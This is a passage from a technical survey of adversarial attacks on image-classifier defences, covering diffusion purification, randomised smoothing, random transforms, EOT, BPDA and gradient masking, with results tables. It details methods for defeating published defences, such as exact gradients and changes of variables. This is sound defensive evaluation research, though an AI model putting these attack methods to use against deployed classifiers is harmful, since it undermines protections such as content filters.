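DiffPure, the third defence that Lucas and colleagues tested, behaved differently from the other two. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed seed. Accuracy rose to 83% when the defence alternated between two seeds, and with three it matched the fully random version. The researchers concluded that most of the robustness came from the deterministic cleaning process, because accuracy was still 67% with one fixed seed.

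Liu and colleagues found a much larger drop. They attacked a DDPM purifier on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, using exact gradients and a budget of 8/255, and varied which random numbers the attacker knew. Forward noise is added before cleaning, and reverse noise is added during it.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither set of noise | 47.27% |
| Forward noise only | 45.41% |
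| Reverse noise only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Knowing only the forward noise was of little use because the reverse noise still made the output unpredictable. With DDIM, a variant that adds no noise during cleaning, knowing the forward noise was enough to remove almost all of the defence's robustness.

Liu and Wei tested DDPM purifiers with both fixed and changing seeds. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, and 200 from ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. Every attack took 40 steps, and the EOT attacks averaged over 15 draws per step.

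| Dataset | No attack | Changing seeds | Changing seeds with EOT | Fixed seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Fixing the seeds barely affected accuracy on unattacked images, so the drop came from the attack. The purifier still provided some protection, since Liu and colleagues measured 0% accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 classifier of the same design with no purifier. Liu and Wei attribute this remaining robustness to purification shrinking small differences between images.

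They divide the measured robustness into two parts:

$$\text{measured robustness} = \text{robustness with fixed seeds} + \text{randomness residual}$$

Of the 59.3% measured with EOT on CIFAR-10, 23.7 points remain when the seeds are fixed. Liu and Wei call this part "bona fide" robustness and attribute the other 35.6 points to gradient masking. The part attributed to masking depends on the attack as well as the defence, since it would be 48.2 points for the same defence without EOT.

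The ImageNet figures are less reliable because exact gradients took too much computation, so Liu and Wei used BPDA with both fixed and changing seeds. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the identity is a poor stand-in for a diffusion purifier, which changes even clean images substantially. With exact gradients and the same budget and type of classifier, Du and colleagues reduced ImageNet accuracy to 24% without knowing the draw, whereas BPDA reduced it only to 29.5% with the draw known. The two purifiers differed, and Du and colleagues used only 100 images, but their result suggests that 29.5% overstates the known-draw accuracy.

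### One draw or the average of fifty

A purifier normally cleans each image once, and the classifier labels the result. It could also clean the image many times and average the classifier's scores. To compare the two, Du and colleagues saved their adversarial images and scored them both ways. They used 510 CIFAR-10 images, 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step.

| Purifier and scoring | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, budget 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, budget 0.5 |
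|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, one draw | 82.55% | 41.56% | 64.71% |
| DDPM, average of 50 | 90.79% | 35.48% | 68.23% |
| Continuous diffusion, one draw | 88.82% | 43.53% | 70.00% |
| Continuous diffusion, average of 50 | 93.33% | 41.76% | 77.65% |

Averaging over draws raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and lowered it under the ℓ∞ attack, although each comparison used the same defence and the same saved images. The averaged prediction usually matches the result of most draws. An image that the model gets right on 70% of draws counts as 0.7 correct in the average single-draw accuracy, but usually as fully correct after averaging. One that it gets right on only 30% of draws usually counts as wrong after averaging. Averaging therefore tends to raise accuracy when an attack leaves most images correct on more than half of draws, and to lower it when an attack pushes many images below half.

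Single draws also make small tests noisy. Du and colleagues attacked the continuous purifier three times on the same 60 images. Scoring one draw per image gave accuracies from 48.33% to 58.33%, while averaging 50 draws gave 55.00% to 58.33%.

### Why the fixed-seed figures differ

The fixed-seed accuracy of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 ranges from 16.80% to 67% across the three studies. Their methods differed in several ways:

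| | Lucas and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Liu and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier | DiffPure | DDPM | DDPM |
| Attack | A-PGD from AutoAttack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
| Gradient | From DiffPure's published code | Exact | Exact |
| Budget | Not stated | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Accuracy with random draws | 88% | 47.27% with EOT | 59.3% with EOT |
| Accuracy with fixed draws | 67% | 16.80% | 23.7% |

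The way the gradient was computed probably explains much of the difference. DiffPure's original tests used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient to save memory. Lucas and colleagues ran the published code and do not mention replacing that method. They measured 88% accuracy when attacking the random version, close to the 89% that DiffPure scores on unattacked images, so the attack had almost no effect.

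The 67% figure also looks too high. Du and colleagues attacked a purifier of the same continuous type without knowing the random draw. Using exact gradients and a budget of 8/255, they reduced its accuracy to 43.53%. The best attacker does at least as well when it knows the draw, so the true known-draw accuracy should be no higher than 43.53%. If Lucas and colleagues used the same budget as DiffPure's own tests, their fixed-seed attack missed many adversarial examples.

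They may not have fixed all the randomness. They describe the initial noise as the only random part of DiffPure, but its cleaning process also uses random noise. If that noise kept changing, their fixed-seed version was only partly deterministic. In tests by Liu and colleagues, accuracy fell by less than two points when the attacker knew only the initial noise. The drop from 88% to 67% is much larger, so resetting the seed may have fixed some of the cleaning noise too.

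The rise to 83% with two alternating seeds also depends on the attack. A-PGD sets its step size according to whether the loss has been improving. If the seed changes between steps, A-PGD compares losses from two different functions. An attack designed for this defence would compute the gradient under each seed at every step and average the two gradients.

### Is EOT a transfer attack?

Liu and Wei argue that EOT is a transfer attack whenever the defence draws new random numbers for scoring. The attacker optimises the image against an average over many draws, while the tester scores it on a single draw that the attacker never used.

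To test the idea, they optimised images under one fixed seed and scored them under another. Accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, not far above the 71.9% and 63.7% they measured with changing seeds and no EOT. One would expect a small difference in this direction, because an attack with changing seeds already averages over draws across its steps.

They also compared the directions in which the attacks changed the image, using a correlation where 1 means identical directions. The correlation was 0.08 between attacks on two different fixed seeds and 0.17 between an EOT attack and an attack on one fixed seed. They conclude that EOT only partly closes the gap between the attacker's direction and the best direction for the random draw used in scoring.

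We should expect a low correlation even if EOT works perfectly. In a simple model where the best directions for any two draws have a correlation of 0.08, each direction combines a component shared by all draws with one that is unrelated from draw to draw. Averaging over infinitely many draws leaves only the shared component, whose correlation with any single draw's direction is √0.08, or about 0.28. With 15 draws, the expected correlation is about 0.21. The measured 0.17 is a little lower, but in this model an attacker who can't know the draw can't get close to 1.

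Liu and Wei use a geometric model to explain why the correlation matters. Each draw has a most damaging direction, and the attack succeeds if the perturbation goes far enough in that direction, regardless of its components in other directions. The successful perturbations form a cap around that direction on the surface of a sphere.

They checked this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using a classifier without a purifier. They gradually turned random perturbations towards the adversarial direction while keeping their size constant. Accuracy usually fell abruptly, as the model predicts. On average, it dropped from 75% to 25% over roughly a ninth of the range from purely random to purely adversarial.

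This model gives some support to the idea that hiding the draw provides real protection. If the damaging directions differ greatly between draws, a single perturbation may not move far enough along most of them. But a draw can have several caps, and a weaker direction shared by many draws might still be enough to fool the model. The purifier tests don't settle this, because every attack on an unknown draw had a correlation below about 0.2 with the fixed-seed attack, so there are no data between about 0.2 and 1.

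### Protection or masking?

The remainder counts as protection if no perturbation within the budget fools the model on most draws and the attacker really can't learn the draw. If such a perturbation exists and the attack missed it, the remainder is masking. Both can contribute to the same result. Write K for the known-draw accuracy, U for the lowest accuracy that any perturbation could achieve with the draw unknown, and M for the accuracy the tester measured with the draw unknown. Then

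$$M - K = (U - K) + (M - U)$$

The first term on the right is protection, and the second is masking, which is robustness that the tester reported only because the attack was too weak. In the example with transforms A and B, K is 0% and both U and M are 50%, so the whole gap is protection. Now suppose a third perturbation fools the model with either transform, but the attack doesn't find it. U is now 0%, so the whole gap is masking, but the tester still measures 0% for K and 50% for M.

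Liu and Wei's division treats everything beyond the fixed-seed accuracy as masking, so it has no separate term for protection. Liu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that randomness is the main source of diffusion purification's robustness because it keeps the attacker from finding the most effective direction.

To support this, they gave the attacker 128 known sets of noise and averaged the attack direction over all of them. Moving 128 images in that direction raised the loss only moderately, while a direction computed for one known set of noise raised it sharply. They conclude that no attack direction works for every set of noise, even when the attacker knows all of them.

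The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It took the direction from a single gradient step and then moved the images further along the same line. An attack that recomputed the gradient after each step might find a better perturbation. An attacker also doesn't need to fool the classifier on every random draw, since fooling it on most draws would reduce accuracy to below half.

Some of the remainder that Liu and Wei report almost certainly comes from their attack settings. Each step was one thirtieth of the budget, so 40 steps in the same direction could move a pixel by 1.33 times the budget. If the averaged gradient had the right sign 60% of the time, those steps would move a pixel by only about 0.27 times the budget on average. A fixed-seed attack loses less from small steps because its gradient signs are more consistent.

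Their measurements of the perturbations support the same conclusion. The EOT attack produced an average ℓ2 change of 1.19 on CIFAR-10. Random noise spread evenly over the permitted range gave 1.00, and changing every colour value by the full 8/255 would give 1.74. The attack's perturbations were therefore not much larger than random noise, although the limit allowed much larger ones.

Liu and colleagues attacked a similar DDPM purifier with steps of 2/255, a quarter of the budget, and measured 47.27% accuracy. Increasing the attack to 200 steps and 20 draws per step lowered this to 41.02%. That is about 18 points below Liu and Wei's 59.3%, a gap about half the size of Liu and Wei's 35.6-point remainder. The classifiers and test images were not identical, so this is only a rough estimate of how much Liu and Wei's attack missed.

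Even against the stronger attack, a gap of 17 to 24 points remains, depending on which fixed-seed result one subtracts. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling, at a slowing rate, as they averaged over more draws, so averaging over even more might reduce the gap further. We don't know how large the gap would be against the best possible attack.

A stronger attack can expose masking by finding perturbations that also work on fresh random draws. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack on random transforms did this on Imagenette, where at least 64.5 of the 70.8 points of accuracy measured under standard EOT were due to masking.

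Protection is harder to establish, because the tester has to rule out every perturbation that could fool the defence on most draws of its random numbers. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that high-confidence attacks on 100 ImageNet images needed a distortion below 0.02 against deterministic defences, but above 0.025 or 0.035 against two random ones, depending on the amount of noise. A better attack might have needed less distortion, so these results don't establish protection.

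The two explanations also lead to different advice about designing a defence. Liu and colleagues suggest increasing the variance of the attacker's gradients. When they added more randomness to DiffPure's cleaning process, accuracy under an EOT attack rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. The gain under attack could mean that fewer perturbations work across most draws, or that ten draws per step now give a worse estimate of the gradient.

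## Does removing the randomness remove real protection?

Removing a defence's randomness often removes little protection against a white-box attacker. Some of the robustness credited to random transforms comes from errors the model makes before any attack, and a random defence can be weaker than a deterministic one if the attacker is allowed repeated attempts. Removing randomness can remove real protection when the randomness supports a proof of robustness, or when the attacker has few queries or doesn't know the defence. The case of diffusion purification, whose measured accuracy fell sharply under fixed seeds, remains disputed.

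### A random defence in one dimension

Gao and colleagues explain the first point with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes, −1 and +1. Inputs in each class are normally distributed with variance 1, centred on −1 for class −1 and on +1 for class +1. The classifier outputs the sign of the input, and the attacker may shift each input by up to ε.

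They define robust accuracy as the share of initially correct points that stay correct under attack, whereas most reported figures count all test inputs. The undefended classifier scores Φ(1 − ε)/Φ(1), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With ε = 0.5, this is 0.691/0.841, or 82.2%.

The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. If the noise also has variance 1, the two classes are now centred on 0 and 2 with variance 2, while the classifier's threshold is still at 0. The share that survives becomes

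$$\frac{\Phi(-0.5/\sqrt{2}) + \Phi(1.5/\sqrt{2})}{\Phi(0) + \Phi(2/\sqrt{2})} = \frac{0.362 + 0.856}{0.5 + 0.921} \approx 85.7\%$$

Retraining moves the threshold to 1, halfway between the shifted classes. A majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining noise and gives the same answers as the original classifier.

| Version | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct points that survive |
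|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, model retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

With the noise, the share of all points that the classifier gets right under attack falls from 69.1% to 60.9%. The last column shows an apparent gain in robustness because it leaves out points that were already misclassified before the attack. The noise causes many of these errors, and half of class −1 is now misclassified without any attack.

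Gao and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the defence provides strictly less robustness as the classifier becomes more invariant, meaning that its answer depends less on the random draw. In the limiting case, whatever the setting, the model gives the same answer for every draw of the transform as it gives without the transform, so an attack that fools the undefended model also fools the defended one.

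The model is a narrow test of randomness, though. The original classifier is already the best possible one for these two bell curves, with or without an attack, so no transform could have improved on 69.1%. The most damaging direction is also towards the other class for every draw, so hiding the draw can't help. It could help in the earlier example because transforms A and B each required a different perturbation.

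### Training the model to tolerate the transforms

Gao and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in real networks. They took a classifier with 96.9% accuracy on Imagenette and put up to six of BaRT's random transforms in front of it. They then fine-tuned it on transformed images, as defenders usually do to recover accuracy. They attacked it before and after fine-tuning with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and took every prediction by majority vote over 500 random draws.

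Fine-tuning raised accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The success rate counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the low rates before fine-tuning may partly reflect the same change of denominator. This doesn't affect the main result, because an attack that succeeds on nearly all of those images leaves the model with almost no accuracy.

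The loss was smaller when the defence was Gaussian noise. Targeted attacks on the original model were almost impossible at a noise level of 0.3 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, but they became much more effective once the model had been trained to tolerate the noise.

These results suggest that much of the protection came from the model's unfamiliarity with the transforms, which also made it less accurate. Gao and colleagues recommend designing future defences so that their predictions vary only on adversarial images, which could avoid this trade-off between protection and accuracy. Purification has a similar goal, since it is meant to preserve the content of ordinary images.

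### An attacker who keeps trying

Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who submits the same input to a random defence repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If the defence classifies that input correctly with probability p, and the runs are independent, it classifies all N attempts correctly with probability p^N. At p = 0.9, that probability is 59% for five attempts and 12% for twenty. A deterministic defence gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the input doesn't help the attacker.

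Lucas and colleagues state the comparison for each input separately, as p^N ≤ q, where q is the deterministic version's accuracy on it. This can fail. If the fixed draw happens to misclassify an input with p = 0.9, then q is 0, while the random version still has a 59% chance of surviving five attempts. The correct statement compares averages. Write q_{x,d} = 1 if the deterministic version classifies input x correctly with the fixed draw d, and 0 otherwise. Then

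$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[p_x^N\right] \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[p_x\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x,d}\left[q_{x,d}\right]$$

The inequality holds because raising a probability to a higher power never increases it. The equality holds because d comes from the same distribution as the random version's draws. The result is an average over possible choices of d, so one unlucky fixed draw could still do worse than the random defence.

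Suppose the defence always gets 80% of inputs right and gets the other 20% right on half of its runs. The deterministic version scores 90% on average, however often the attacker tries. The random version also scores 90% against a single attempt, but only about 80% against ten.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. The random version became less accurate than the deterministic one as attempts accumulated, even with the published setting of 100 copies per vote. Voting delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because even if each vote is wrong only about 2% of the time, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 100 attempts is nearly 90%.

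How much this matters depends on the application. Someone trying to get a banned image past an upload filter may have many attempts and need only one success. Randomness makes the task harder for an attacker who must succeed every time. In the example above, the deterministic version is wrong on all ten runs for an average of 10% of inputs, and the random version for about 0.02%. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* allows only one submission per original image, so its results don't cover an attacker who tries repeatedly.

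### The proof behind randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives the strongest reason to keep randomness, because it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as the class that a base classifier f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the image. If f returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

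$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a share of the bell curve back into a position on it.

With two classes, the formula for the guaranteed radius reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the centre of the noise by δ. Of the classifiers that return the right class with probability p_A before the move, the most vulnerable has a straight boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of returning the right class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half while ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

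On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 19% at a radius of 2. Both radii are small compared with the ℓ2 change of about 12 that results from changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 8/255.

The smoothed classifier is deterministic, since it is defined by exact probabilities. Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 random draws and use a cautious lower limit for p_A. Their procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. The 0.1% bound assumes the noise is independent of the image.

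Once the noise is fixed and known, an attacker can choose the image to suit it. With a single noise pattern r, the defended model is f(x + r), so the attacker can find an adversarial example for f near x + r and subtract r to get one for the defended model. With 100 fixed patterns, the attacker must fool a vote of 100 shifted copies of f, which is harder, but Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover fixed noise. Lucas and colleagues accept this loss, although their attacks did about equally well against the fixed and random versions.

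### Deterministic versions that keep a guarantee

In theory, a vote over enough fixed draws keeps much of a random defence's robustness. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, draw t sets of random numbers in advance and always take the majority vote over them. They call an image's worst-case error the highest probability of a wrong answer that any permitted perturbation can cause, and choose a margin η between 0 and ½. If

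$$t = \frac{100}{\eta^2} \log\frac{|A|}{\delta}$$

where |A| is the number of permitted versions of the image, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fixed vote fails on at most a share δ of images beyond those whose worst-case error is ½ − η or more. The result covers every permitted perturbation at once, so it holds even against an attacker who knows all the draws.

The difficulty is the number of draws required. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so an image can have up to 17^3072 versions. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 87 million draws. Hoeffding's inequality, which has a better constant, reduces that to about 435,000, still far above the 100 used for ordinary predictions. Removing the randomness can also reduce robustness. If the random classifier's worst-case error averages 10%, up to a quarter of images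 could have a worst-case error of 40% or more, which would put them outside the guarantee.

Ahmadi and colleagues needed far fewer draws in practice. They tested a CIFAR-10 defence that gives the network's first layer random filters. A vote of 11 models, each trained with its own fixed filters, was 63.0% accurate under PGD, against 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. Training 11 separate models may by itself explain the small gain. Both versions were more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, at 67.0% and 65.9%. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so it probably wasn't working properly here.

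A specially designed transform can avoid sampling. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) split the range of each pixel value at a random point and replace the value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. A small change to a pixel affects the result only if the split falls between the old and new values. The chance of this is proportional to the size of the change, so the total change over all pixels (the ℓ1 norm) limits how far the average class scores can move.

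The argument works even if the splits for different pixels depend on one another, so one choice from a short list can set every split. Because image files store only 256 levels per colour, the defence can run the whole list and compute the averages exactly. This makes the certificate exact too, and it takes less time to compute than one based on random samples. A deterministic defence can therefore have a guarantee, but this one covers only the ℓ1 norm, and fixing the seed of an ordinary smoothing defence doesn't provide it.

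In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues found a related contrast in language models. Stronger attacks reduced most of the deterministic defences they tested to nearly 0% robustness but gave only loose upper bounds on the robustness of random ones, so they propose certification as a complement to attacks.

### Choosing at random between classifiers

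There is also a theoretical argument that randomness can help even against a white-box attacker. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) treats the problem as a game in which a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker then chooses perturbations. It proves that, in its setting, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee than any given deterministic defence. Transforms A and B show how this can happen, because an attacker who has to guess between them wins only half the time.

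*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that picking one of several models at random is never less robust than using the worst of them. Mixing models this way therefore can't reduce robustness if they are about equally robust. This guarantee doesn't apply to averaging the models' raw scores.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) broke a practical defence built on the game argument, using an attack designed for random mixtures, and found that earlier adaptive attacks had overestimated the defence's robustness. The theorem may still be right about the best mixture, but it doesn't show that a particular mixture is good. These guarantees also cover only a single attempt, so a persistent attacker could keep trying until they get a favourable draw.

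### Attackers with few queries

Many real attackers can't see a model's weights, only its outputs. They can estimate a slope by comparing the scores of two nearby images, x and x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ is the step size. If the defence adds fresh noise of size ν to every query, the noise also changes the difference between the scores, which makes the estimate less reliable. A finite-difference check is unreliable for the same reason when the blur changes between runs. Fixing the noise would make the comparison exact again and remove this protection.

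Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, find that the ratio of the defence's noise size ν to the attacker's step size μ matters most. Their upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with an undefended model, noise as large as the attacker's step raises this limit about sixfold, and noise twice as large raises it about fifteenfold. Because this is an upper limit, an attacker might succeed with fewer queries.

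*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box* (2021) reports that even small noise works well against eight attacks of this kind. Qin and colleagues think earlier work overestimated how well small noise protects, because attackers can take larger steps. When both the noise and the step were 0.01, one common attack almost never failed. However, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 made the slope estimates less accurate and increased the failure rates of two attacks on ImageNet from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

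An attacker can also repeat each query and average the scores, as in EOT, but halving the noise takes four times as many queries. A smoothing defence votes over many noisy copies of the input, which already does some of this averaging for the attacker. The voting makes predictions more stable but may therefore weaken the protection against query-based attacks.

*RobustBlack* (2024) describes work in which randomising a network's internal features protected it better than randomising the input, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who can read the model's scores. Gao and colleagues agree that random transforms hinder attackers who can make only a few queries. They add that an attacker may be able to work out which transforms the defence uses and then average over them on a private copy, unless the set of transforms keeps changing.

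Randomness also makes a defence harder to test. Lucas and colleagues point out that attacks using only the model's answers are useful for exposing gradient masking, and that randomness makes these attacks less reliable.

### Attackers who don't know the defence

Randomness can also help against an attacker who has the network but doesn't know about the transform. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* tested this with images that up to 11 attacks had produced against the undefended network. The table gives the average accuracy on those images for several deterministic transforms, with and without random noise added to each pixel first.

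| Dataset and transform | Attacked images, no noise | Attacked images, with noise | Ordinary images, no noise | Ordinary images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5-bit colour | 20.6% | 49.2% | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median filter | 77.3% | 78.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet, 5-bit colour | 30.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median filter | 68.1% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 57.0% |

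Adding noise greatly improved weak deterministic transforms but barely improved those that were already effective. On ImageNet, noise alone scored 67.8%, about the same as the deterministic median filter. A defender facing this kind of attacker could therefore get much of the benefit of noise from a better fixed transform.

An attacker who knew the defences could defeat all the random ones in the study, but doing so took more computation. Against deterministic colour reduction, the attacker's chosen class reached a probability of 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. With noise added, it took about 45 or 140 iterations to reach 0.6, depending on the noise level. The delay might matter if the attacker has to craft each image in real time, but anyone with a copy of the model can prepare the image in advance.

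## Can a deterministic, differentiable defence still mislead the attack?

A deterministic, differentiable defence can still give an attack a gradient of zero, for example when the true value is too small for the computer to store. A tester may also replace a correct gradient that is slow to compute with a poor approximation. A transform that shrinks the attacker's changes to the input protects the model and also shrinks the gradient, so a small gradient isn't always a sign of gradient masking.

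### A loss that saturates

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a raw score, or logit, that is 5 higher than the wrong class's. The model then assigns the wrong class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. If the defender multiplies both logits by 40, the gap becomes 200. This doesn't change which logit is higher, so every image keeps its label and every adversarial example still works.

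PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Croce and Hein give its gradient for any number of classes. With two classes it reduces to

$$\nabla_x L = p_{\text{wrong}} \left(\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where z stands for a logit and p for a probability. With a gap of 200, the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Multiplying the logits makes the bracket 40 times larger, which hardly matters. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

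PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would not stop it by itself, but rounding can. When the gap between the correct logit and the others exceeds about 17, the computer rounds the correct class's probability to 1, which removes the part of the gradient that lowers the correct logit. Above about 100, the part that raises the other logits also becomes zero, and PGD stops changing the pixels.

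The usual fix is to have the attack maximise the difference between the logits, z_wrong − z_correct, instead of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this difference is ∇z_wrong − ∇z_correct, without the tiny probability that multiplies it in the cross-entropy gradient. With two classes, it points in the same direction as the true cross-entropy gradient and differs only in size.

Croce and Hein note that dividing the logits by an extreme constant could defeat this loss too. They propose dividing the loss by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. With a correct logit of 10 and wrong ones of 5 and 2, the result is −5/8. Multiplying all three logits by 40 gives −200/320, which is the same value. This version needs at least three classes.

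The choice of loss matters for ordinary models as well. Croce and Hein ran their improved PGD on 43 deterministic models and measured an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit difference and 48.53% with the ratio. Saturation may not explain the whole gap, because with more than two classes the losses can also push the attack towards different wrong classes.

### Transforms that run many steps

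Gradients can vanish or explode when a transform applies the same operation many times, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps together. If each step shrinks small changes by 10%, 100 steps shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, and 1,500 steps shrink it to about 10⁻⁶⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If each step enlarges small changes by 10%, 1,500 steps multiply the gradient by about 10⁶², which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

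A vanishing gradient can mislead the attack when the defence's steps shrink tiny changes to the input more than larger ones. Suppose a purifier searches for the nearest of several clean-looking images. After a tiny change, the search still ends at the same image, so the gradient is close to zero. A larger change can make it end at a different image, which the model may misclassify. If the steps shrank every change equally, the gradient would not mislead the attack, because the attacker's perturbation would vanish too.

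In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) proposed a defence of this kind that runs gradient descent to find an input z for which a generative network G produces an image G(z) close to the one received. They tested it by unrolling the search and backpropagating through all of it. Even with no limit on how much it could change an image, their attack fooled the most vulnerable model on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. An attack with no such limit should always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues took the result as a sign that unrolling the search had broken the gradient.

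The remedy was a change of variables. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z instead of over the pixels. The purifier drops out of the calculation because f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).

For Defense-GAN, the generator itself can serve as h, since an ideal version of the defence would not alter an image that the generator can produce exactly. The attack minimises

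$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original x, the second rewards a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between them. Each step passes through the generator only once, so 50,000 steps took under a minute per image. The attack always succeeded against the ideal defence, and the average change it needed was only 1.46 times that needed against an undefended classifier.

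This attack failed against the real defence, whose search is imperfect, so the only working attack was BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. BPDA ignores what the search does, so we can't tell how many of the other 55% the search really protected.

PixelDefend's proposers also did not test it properly, because they dismissed attacks through the whole defence, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoided both problems and cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

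### Diffusion purification and the memory problem

A diffusion purifier with fixed noise is deterministic, and each denoising step is a differentiable network, so the chain rule gives a correct gradient. But ordinary backpropagation needs a lot of memory to compute it, because it stores the intermediate results of every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports up to 25 GB for five denoising steps with a 2 GB model. At that rate, 100 steps would need more than 400 GB.

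*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure and used the adjoint method to avoid storing the intermediate images needed to compute the gradient. The method treats denoising as a differential equation and reconstructs those images by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. This keeps memory use constant, but the gradient is accurate only if the solver's numerical error is small.

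For example, suppose a value starts at 1 and each step removes 10% of the current value, leaving 0.349 after ten steps. The same simple solver, run backwards, adds 10% at each step and arrives at 0.904 instead of 1, so the method would calculate slopes at the wrong values.

With adjoint gradients, DiffPure scored 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, when the best defences without diffusion scored about 65%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, then replaced the adjoint gradients by backpropagating through a shorter chain, which removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and so fitted in memory. Under PGD with EOT, accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter chain.

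The choice of attack also mattered, since accuracy under AutoAttack was still 63.60% even with the better gradients. Adjoint gradients also gave misleading results for SODEF, a defence based on a differential equation with no random noise. SODEF scored 57.76% with adjoint gradients, apparently better than the 53.69% its classifier scored without the defence. With exact gradients it scored 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

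In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) computed exact gradients for DiffPure and compared the result with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at the same budget.

| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Exact, in an earlier study with a smaller attack | 53.52% |
| Shorter chain | 51.13% |
| Exact, 200 steps and 20 draws per step | 45.83% |

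The earlier study's attack with exact gradients did slightly worse than the attack on a shorter chain. Li and colleagues attribute this to too few attack steps or random draws, so a correct gradient did not make up for a weak search. Doubling either the steps or the draws in their own attack changed the result by less than half a point. That attack runs the denoising network 400,000 times per image (200 attack steps × 20 draws × 100 denoising steps).

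Much of that computation is avoidable. With DDIM, which adds no noise during cleaning, accuracy under attack was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. Using one step instead of 100 lowered accuracy on unattacked images only from 93.50% to 91.80%, and testing the defence took about a hundredth of the computation.

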